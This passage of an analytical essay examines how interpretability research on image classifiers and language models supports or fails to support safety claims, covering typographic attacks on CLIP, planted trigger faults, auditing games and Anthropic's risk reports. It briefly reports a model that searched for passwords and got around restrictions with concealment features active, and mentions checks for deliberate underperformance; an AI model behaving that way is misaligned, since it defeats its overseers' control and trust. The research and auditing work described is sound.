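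Faults of this kind are also very common. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search for them in ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier. The search covered 5,000 pairs of categories that the network tends to confuse. For all but one pair, it found an ordinary picture that changed at least one photograph's classification from the first category to the second. It also found working patches for all nine previously published examples, including the three from the atlas. Because there are thousands of these faults, a tool can find a few without being very sensitive.

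### Words that mislead CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied it with the same tools the team had used on InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to a subject in almost any form, including one that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people's faces barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

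Studying these neurons led researchers to a way of making the model misclassify images. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues printed words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels on average.

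| Text on the photograph | Resulting category | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% | Looking at neurons |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% | Trying category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Looking at neurons |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | Looking at neurons |

Anyone who suspected that CLIP could read might have tried "shark" without looking inside the model. "Meow" is less obvious, and studying the neurons clearly helped in choosing it. But the discovery of the fault didn't come entirely from studying neurons. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images.

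In one example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label saying "iPod" as an iPod. Rohin Shah questioned how serious this mistake was. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP might represent both the apple and the label, and output "iPod" only because it had to complete a caption with a single category. He later reported that better prompts greatly reduced such errors. This is a fair objection to saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod, but it applies less to the success rates in the table, which come from a classifier trained on CLIP's activations and don't depend on prompt wording.

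The CLIP study also shows how much researchers can miss when they examine only neurons. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons in one late layer to be interpretable, and another 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts. Yet CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and the team found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a meaningful combination of neurons that would explain this. They knew about the ability because they had tried the model on their own photographs, and they would probably have missed it if they had relied on the neurons alone.

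Knowing about a fault makes it easier to repair. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues identified the attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, that carry written words into CLIP's final representation. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by up to 22 points and lowered it on a set of ordinary photographs by less than one point. The problem remains, however, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes another defense, partly because the search used in *Dyslexify* becomes less reliable in deeper models.

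### Hidden faults with known answers

In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 12 planted faults, each of which makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger is present. There were four faults of each of three kinds:

- **Patches:** a small picture anywhere in the image, such as a smiley emoji that produces the answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles:** a change to the look of the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture that produces "ice cream".
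- **Natural features:** an everyday object in the scene, such as a fork that produces "cicada".

The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, so the methods only had to highlight it. Most struggled to beat a simple program that highlights edges.

They then compared nine tools that create or select images to reveal a trigger without needing examples of it. Seven were existing tools, including four versions of feature visualization, and two were new. A different group of 100 people saw each tool's images, and another group saw the images from all nine. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

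With the best single tool, people answered correctly 49% of the time. If they guessed at random among the eight options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 42% of cases (0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49). None of the tools worked on the style faults. Using all nine tools together gave the best average, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

The result for inner neurons is especially relevant to the circuits program. For each fault, the researchers chose ten neurons from the layer before the output that strongly supported the wrong category, and made feature visualizations of them. These visualizations were less helpful than those of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together usually represent a trigger, and that individual neurons add distracting features unrelated to the fault.

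This is evidence against being able to find faults by looking at pictures of a few important neurons. It is weaker evidence about the circuits team's methods, because the participants saw only ten pictures per fault and couldn't look at weights, inspect dataset examples or run follow-up experiments. An expert with a day for each fault might have done much better.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) followed up by inviting experts to beat the 49% record and to identify four more natural-feature triggers by any method. One entry set a new record. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. Style faults remained hard to find, but across the two studies, at least one method had helped people find each of the patch and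 natural-feature faults.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the faulty network with a normal one. One looked for concepts that affected a category's score in the faulty network but not in the normal one. This approach would be much less useful for finding faults that InceptionV1 learned in ordinary training, because no fault-free copy exists and a second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn many of the same misleading associations.

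*Auditing Visualizations* (2022) is a study of whether visualizations can show that anything is wrong with a network. Denain and Steinhardt compared 24 unusual ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones. One of their five methods made feature visualizations of a whole layer's response to a photograph. A network counted as detected if its visualizations differed from the normal ones by more than any normal network's did.

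This method detected all ten networks trained in obviously unusual ways, most of which had lower overall accuracy. Of the 14 with subtler problems, it detected the six with hidden triggers but only one of the four that had learned to rely on a misleading cue. It missed the network trained on photographs with blurred faces and all three networks trained without one of the categories. Those three misclassified every photograph of the missing category, so measuring accuracy by category would have exposed them.

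### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues point out that planted faults tend to create an unusually strong association between trigger and answer, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. The search was also easier because people knew a fault existed and the tools were set to investigate a specific wrong answer. Someone searching for an unknown fault in InceptionV1 would have to consider all 1,000 categories. If four of them had serious faults and the other 996 each had a 2% chance of looking suspicious, a search that found all four would also raise about 20 false alarms.

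Planted faults are harder to find in other ways. Nothing about a fork's appearance suggests a cicada, whereas a baseball's stitching looks a little like a shark's mouth. Natural faults often come from things that appear together in the training photographs, so a person can guess some of them from the photographs alone. A planted trigger may not occur in the available data at all, in which case an activation atlas would miss it, because the atlas shows only activations that its photographs produce.

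The 49% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often people would find natural faults. It is probably too high for subtle ones, because nobody will tell people where to look. The competition's organizers call their benchmark a basic sanity check, which seems about right.

A success on such a benchmark shows that a tool can find some faults of that kind. But finding nothing is only weak evidence that a fault is absent, unless the tool usually detects that fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain fault, and a tool would find it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 0.29/0.79, or 37%. If the tool found 90% of such faults, the chance would fall to 9%. For a style fault that the tool can't detect, it would stay at 50%.

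### Newer searches

Researchers have since automated more of the search, usually on newer models than InceptionV1. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) comes closest to the circuits program because it looks for faults in the connections between learned features. Chen, Li and Peng studied vision transformers using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns connections across layers. Their method flags a feature as a misleading cue if it connects strongly to a category but rarely appears in photographs of that category.

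In one network, the method flagged graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. Both matched earlier findings, but the paper gives only these two examples. The method would also miss a misleading cue that appears in most photographs of a category, because it treats strong, common features as genuine evidence. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues removed features for land and water backgrounds from CLIP. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

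*BlueGlass* (2025) reports a similar discovery in an object detector. A sparse autoencoder feature for hands was active when the detector reported knives or cell phones, sometimes when neither was there. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that detecting misleading associations is still a significant challenge, and notes that sparse autoencoders often find nothing when the data differ from the training data.

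Researchers can also find faults without looking inside the network. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that guesses what a model relies on, creates or edits images to test the guess, and revises it if the model's scores don't fit. The agent found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had reported either before. A fair test of the circuits approach would therefore have to check whether access to neurons and weights reveals faults that an equally long search of this kind misses.

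Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 models with known faults of 18 types, and it described weaker faults less accurately. Another ten models each relied on two attributes. Five of them needed both at once, as with a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent identified both attributes in four of these. The other five needed only one of the two, and the agent identified both in just one model, probably because it stopped searching once it found the first.

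## What partial understanding can support in a safety claim

Researchers who study part of a network and then call the whole network safe can make the same mistake as the AI agent that stopped searching too soon. Whether their conclusion is justified depends on the kind of claim they make.

| Claim | Example from InceptionV1 | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| This part does X | Neuron 3b:379 detects curves | Studying the part |
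| The network sometimes does X | A small baseball can turn a grey whale into a great white shark | One photograph in which it happens |
| The network never does X | No small object can turn a grey whale into a great white shark | Checking every relevant part or every image, or a proof |

Studying one part of the network can establish what that part does, even if little is known about the rest. It can also lead researchers to a possible fault, but to confirm it they still need a photograph that the network misclassifies, because later layers may cancel out that part's effect. One such photograph is enough to refute a claim that the network never makes that mistake.

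Supporting a "never" claim is much harder. Nobody can test every image, since there are about 10^362,500 possible ones (150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values). Checking each of InceptionV1's 5,808 neurons looks far more practical, which is much of the appeal of interpretability for safety. But a neuron is harmless only if it never does anything harmful, and that is also a claim about every image. Even for 3b:379, nearly half of the output came from images in which nobody had recognized a curve.

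A few claims about what InceptionV1 will never do follow from its design and require no understanding of its neurons. It never outputs a category outside its list of 1,000, and one photograph never affects its output for the next, because the network has no memory.

Partial understanding can also support a "never" claim if researchers can prove a limit on how much the rest of the network affects the output. Suppose that, for a certain set of photographs, the explained parts always put "grey whale" at least 12 points ahead of "great white shark", and the unexplained parts can change the difference by at most 5. The network then never chooses the shark for those photographs, whatever the unexplained parts compute. Proving a limit that small is hard, because overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If each of twelve layers makes the estimate 1.5 times larger than it should be, the final estimate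 is about 130 times too large, and researchers can only prove a limit of 650 when the true limit is 5.

### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how anyone could show this, but they considered a complete list of the model's features a promising start. With that list, someone could check that no circuit of a certain kind exists, and might also find problems nobody had thought to look for.

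A model that knows about the world has to represent bad behavior, if only to understand a novel. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested the subtler claim that none of a model's deception features take part in certain circuits, rather than that it has no such features.

InceptionV1 has to detect baseballs because "baseball" is one of its categories. The fault is that something like a baseball's stitching also raises the score for "great white shark". Ruling out such faults means checking connections as well as features, and there are many more connections. The final layer alone has about a million, or 16 million with 16 learned features per neuron. A computer could check them quickly, but only if the features had accurate descriptions. Some faults would also run through several layers.

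Superposition makes the list hard to produce. Without it, researchers could identify one feature's direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. In the earlier example, two neurons represent five features whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. Removing the first feature's direction leaves a single line. Two of the other features now point one way along it and two the other way, so researchers can't distinguish the two features in each pair. Removing a second direction leaves nothing, even though the network represented five features.

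Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the features after training, or combine the two. In their toy models, a penalty on activations easily removed superposition, but the models then performed worse. Sparse autoencoders use the second approach, but nobody knows how many features InceptionV1 has, so there is no way to tell when the autoencoders have found them all.

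A list that works only for familiar inputs would not be enough either. In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to lie at right angles to one another, so researchers might be able to understand a network well on a narrow set of inputs, such as photographs of dogs. But Elhage and colleagues argued that a safety claim needs an account that also holds for inputs unlike the training data, which would include the whale with a baseball.

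Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). "Best-case transparency" means picking a piece of a model and understanding it. "Worst-case transparency" means being able to answer questions about the entire model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. Hubinger named the circuits thread as an example of great best-case work. But he thought that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, mostly needs worst-case transparency, which would show that "no part of the model is dangerous" and not just that "this part of the model is safe".

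Hubinger thought explaining individual parts of a model was still useful, because researchers who don't know what it is like to really understand one part can easily fool themselves about the whole. He also thought it could lead directly to understanding the whole, if researchers kept explaining pieces until none were left. He saw scale as the only obstacle to explaining most of a model's main pieces, and thought more researchers could overcome it for a few important models. That seems too optimistic for InceptionV1, where some neurons were hard to explain because they were the wrong unit to study.

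### The chance of missing a harmful neuron

How much reassurance a partial search gives depends on how many harmful parts there are and how the researchers chose what to inspect. Take Olah's figures of 3,000 understood neurons out of 10,000. Suppose the 3,000 were a random sample, all of them proved harmless, and every inspection was reliable. Each harmful neuron then had a 70% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of missing all k of them is about

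P(miss) = 0.7ᵏ

A random sample of 30% of the neurons would miss a single harmful neuron 70% of the time, but it would miss all of a group of eight only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Eight is close to the size of the curve family, so a sample this large would probably include at least one neuron from a harmful mechanism of that size.

The reassurance weakens quickly if the assumptions fail:

| Harmful neurons | Random 3,000 of 10,000 | Random 3,000 of 5,808 | Random 3,000 of 10,000, half of harmful neurons recognized | Each harmful neuron has a 5% chance of inspection |
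|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 48% | 85% | 95% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.3% | 27% | 66% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 0.002% | 9% | 46% |

*Chance that every harmful neuron escapes*

The figures in the column for unreliable inspections are correct only if the mistakes are independent. Eight neurons from one family would look much alike, so an inspector who failed to recognize one would probably fail to recognize the others. In that case the chance of missing all eight would be over 50%.

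The last column is closest to what happened, because Olah's 3,000 leave out every neuron that his team failed to explain. A harmful neuron might be hard to explain because it does something odd. If harmful neurons are always among those that nobody can explain, all eight go undetected every time. The 5% in the table is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure, so the 3,000 neurons put no upper limit on the chance that the team missed a harmful neuron.

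Researchers could put an upper limit on how many of the other 7,000 neurons are harmful by inspecting a random sample. If they inspected 300 and found them all harmless, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 7,000, or 70 neurons, are harmful. Sampling can rule out harm that is common, but if only one neuron were harmful, they would have to inspect 95% of the 7,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

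### Harmless parts that combine

The calculation also assumes that a harmful neuron looks harmful by itself. Hubinger warned that researchers could miss deception both in the parts of a model they can't interpret and in interactions between the parts they can.

A fault can come from how neurons combine, even when each one is reasonable by itself. Suppose the network chooses "great white shark" when the total evidence for it exceeds 5. One neuron detects open water and adds 3, and another detects a pattern of pointed shapes and also adds 3. Neither is enough alone, but a picket fence by a lake activates both and is labeled a shark. Someone who inspected both neurons could describe each perfectly, approve them, and miss the fault.

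A larger mechanism is harder to find if a researcher has to see all its neurons together. With 30% of the neurons inspected, the chance that both members of a pair are in the sample is 0.3², or 9%. For a combination of eight, it is 0.3⁸, or less than one in 10,000. But if any one of eight harmful neurons were enough to reveal the mechanism, a researcher would be unlikely to miss it.

Explaining every neuron would still leave their combinations unchecked. InceptionV1's 5,808 neurons form about 17 million pairs and 33 billion triples. Most of these can't matter much, because the neurons hardly influence each other or never affect the same category, and the weights help to identify the ones that could. This is an advantage of studying circuits over collecting descriptions of neurons.

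### Behavior that may be too large to miss

Some harmful behavior might need so many recognizable parts that a partial search would almost certainly find one. For example, an AI that deceives people over a long period has to reliably keep track of what they know, what it has told them and when they might check, which probably takes many features.

Anthropic (2025) made a related distinction in a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, using evidence from much more than interpretability. It argued that this evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that would require the model to act very reliably for a long time without being detected, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

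An image classifier's mistakes are more like one-off actions than long deceptions. InceptionV1 can confuse a whale with a shark just because a feature responds to stitching as well as teeth. The planted faults were similar. So the argument may be good for long deceptions, but it helps little with the faults people have found in classifiers.

Researchers can also miss large mechanisms. CLIP can recognize San Francisco, which surely takes more than one visual cue, but the team that studied it couldn't find the features responsible.

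### Patterns that carry over to unexamined parts

Olah and colleagues offered another reason for optimism. They kept seeing the same arrangements in different circuits and called them motifs, a term from biology. One example is the union over cases in the dog head circuit. Understanding a motif helps researchers understand other circuits that contain it, and the team thought studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

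If the unexamined half of InceptionV1 consists mostly of familiar motifs, then people know much more about the network than the number of examined neurons would indicate. One strength of this argument is that it doesn't require anyone to have inspected the remaining neurons. The same families of features also appear in several networks, which is evidence for the premise.

A motif describes how a network combines features, but not which features it combines. A union motif can join two views of a dog, but the same arrangement of weights could also join huskies with snow. Finding a familiar motif also doesn't show that a neuron has no other inputs. Motifs can speed up inspection of the remaining parts, but they can't replace it.

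In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued more broadly against relying on general patterns, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. Any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out many of these cases, and the risks are often in the unusual ones. They cited the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

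One circuit in GPT-2 matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but reproduced few of its errors, which a safety analysis would most need to explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is less convincing. They doubt that anyone could compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation of about a paragraph, but Olah never expected one that short. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reported that Olah imagined turning a network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. People can understand any part of the kernel without keeping all of it in their heads, and they can write programs to check the rest. The weakness in Olah's plan is that every part of the code has to be faithful to the network, including the parts that handle rare cases.

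Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down instead, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. Such methods could let researchers find and change a model's tendencies without explaining its circuits. But the problem with "never" claims would remain, because a pattern that indicates dishonesty in every case researchers have tried could still fail in a new one.

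### Finding some faults and starting again

Many uses of interpretability don't require a "never" claim. According to Hubinger's 2019 account, which he described as his own interpretation of Olah's views, the benefit Olah ranked first was a mulligan, or second attempt. Developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, throw it out and train another.

A partial search can reduce the share of networks that are faulty. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained networks have a serious fault, and an audit finds 42% of the faults without raising any false alarms. People identified planted faults at about that rate with the best single tool. The audit rejects 42 networks. Of the 958 that pass, 58 are faulty, so the share falls from 10% to about 6%. That reduction is well worth having, but it doesn't prove that the remaining networks are safe.

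If developers find a fault, throwing out the network and training a new one is fairly safe, because nothing about the new training particularly favors a hidden fault. Training the same network until the tool stops reporting a problem is riskier. Hubinger warned that developers would then have no reason to believe the problem was gone rather than just undetectable. In an image classifier, for example, penalizing one neuron that responds to stitching might just spread the same information over twenty others.

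Olah's team wanted tools that would reliably catch any problem, and tested its progress with what it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The team hoped that success against a deliberate opponent would carry over to problems that arise by accident.

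Olah also hoped in 2019 that more capable models would have clearer concepts, at least up to roughly human level. He had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, less accurate AlexNet. If the trend had continued, each new generation would have been easier to audit. But when Zimmermann and colleagues scored interpretability automatically, more accurate models tended to score lower, which is some evidence against the trend.

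In April 2025, Amodei described a similar goal as an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also stressed that partial progress is useful, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. Anthropic had run its own version of the auditing game, in which one team planted a problem in a language model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

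Detecting most problems doesn't require complete coverage, so the difficulties with "never" claims don't rule out this goal. But elsewhere in the essay, Amodei hoped that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. That is a universal claim, so finding most problems would not establish it.

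### One kind of evidence among several

A month later, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current line of research would produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of AI far more capable than people. Nanda runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to such reliability. He still thought it worth pursuing as one layer of defense among several.

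Nanda accepted that an AI might fake good behavior, but he objected that people applied a double standard. They saw this weakness in behavioral tests but overlooked equally serious ones in interpretability. He thought it would be incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asked, and he wondered whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

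One reader of Nanda's post replied that someone who understands 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything harmful in it. Universal claims would then be about a smaller system with nothing unexplained.

Removing everything unexplained from the network would work in principle, but InceptionV1 is nowhere near ready for it. About half of the neurons and most of the weights would have to go, and the remainder would probably classify photographs very badly. Another participant in the discussion also objected that learned features can carry hidden information in the exact values of their activations, so people may label a part without understanding it. The handwritten curve detectors avoid this problem because a person chose their weights, but they are less robust than the originals.

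In an interview that July with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda discussed a more modest target, which was to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time. This could help a great deal if other techniques filled in the gaps. How much it would help depends on which 10% is missing. Suppose a harmful plan uses one concept, and the tools can detect nine concepts in ten, each with a 90% chance per use. They would miss a single use 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. If the model used the concept repeatedly, the chance of never noticing it would fall toward 10% but no lower, because the tools can never detect one concept in ten.

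Other methods can lower that figure if they fail in different cases. Three methods that each miss 40% of faults would together miss 0.4³, or about 6%, if their failures were independent, but still 40% if they all missed the same faults. In the experiments on image classifiers, nine visualization tools together did little better than the best one, but checking accuracy by category would have exposed faults that the visualizations missed.

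This reply is the most convincing, partly because it doesn't rely on interpretability alone to support a "never" claim. But it requires researchers to measure how often each method fails and whether the methods fail together. Without those measurements, five weak methods that find nothing may provide little more evidence than one.

Nanda's own team moved further in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that the team had shifted from trying to reverse engineer whole models to work it could test on current ones. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, where adjusting the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

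His 2025 post also acknowledged that large numbers of capable AI systems might one day inspect every learned feature in detail. This would remove the shortage of labor that limited Olah's team, and InceptionV1 is small enough to be an easy place to start. But such inspection wouldn't by itself correct errors in the list of features or show that the list was complete.

### Developers' safety arguments in 2026

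Anthropic's risk reports are a good place to see what developers are willing to conclude from partial understanding. In February 2026, Anthropic published one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version and listed four general claims in Anthropic's argument. Two of them were that models trained with Anthropic's current methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of danger. The assessment used interpretability along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of use inside and outside the company, and external testing.

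"Found no evidence" is the right wording for a partial search because it describes what the researchers looked for and didn't find. How much weight it carries depends on how likely they were to find it if it was there. In another risk report that month, Anthropic listed its interpretability investigations beside tests of sabotage ability and of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. It described the investigations as "exploratory", which implies that they didn't check every feature.

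Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) also drew on many kinds of evidence, including the company's experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets.

Interpretability provided more specific evidence about that model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its system card, describes episodes in which the model searched for passwords and got around restrictions while features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active. This is useful evidence about what was happening inside the model, and researchers could obtain it without understanding the rest of the model. If the same features were inactive during other tasks, that would be much weaker evidence that the model wasn't concealing anything, because it might represent concealment in ways nobody has identified.

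The claim in the February reports that comes closest to being universal has little to do with reading circuits. Anthropic argued that its models had limited ability to reason without writing their thoughts down and to complete long software tasks. A model that can't carry out a certain kind of sabotage never will, whatever its features represent. The similar claim that InceptionV1 can't carry a plan over from one photograph to the next is more secure, because it follows from the network's design. Anthropic had to infer its models' limits from tests, so the company's report also considered whether a model might be deliberately underperforming.

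The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited also gets weaker as models improve. In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed that estimate in October and, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. METR's main reason for agreeing was that the models' capabilities were still limited.
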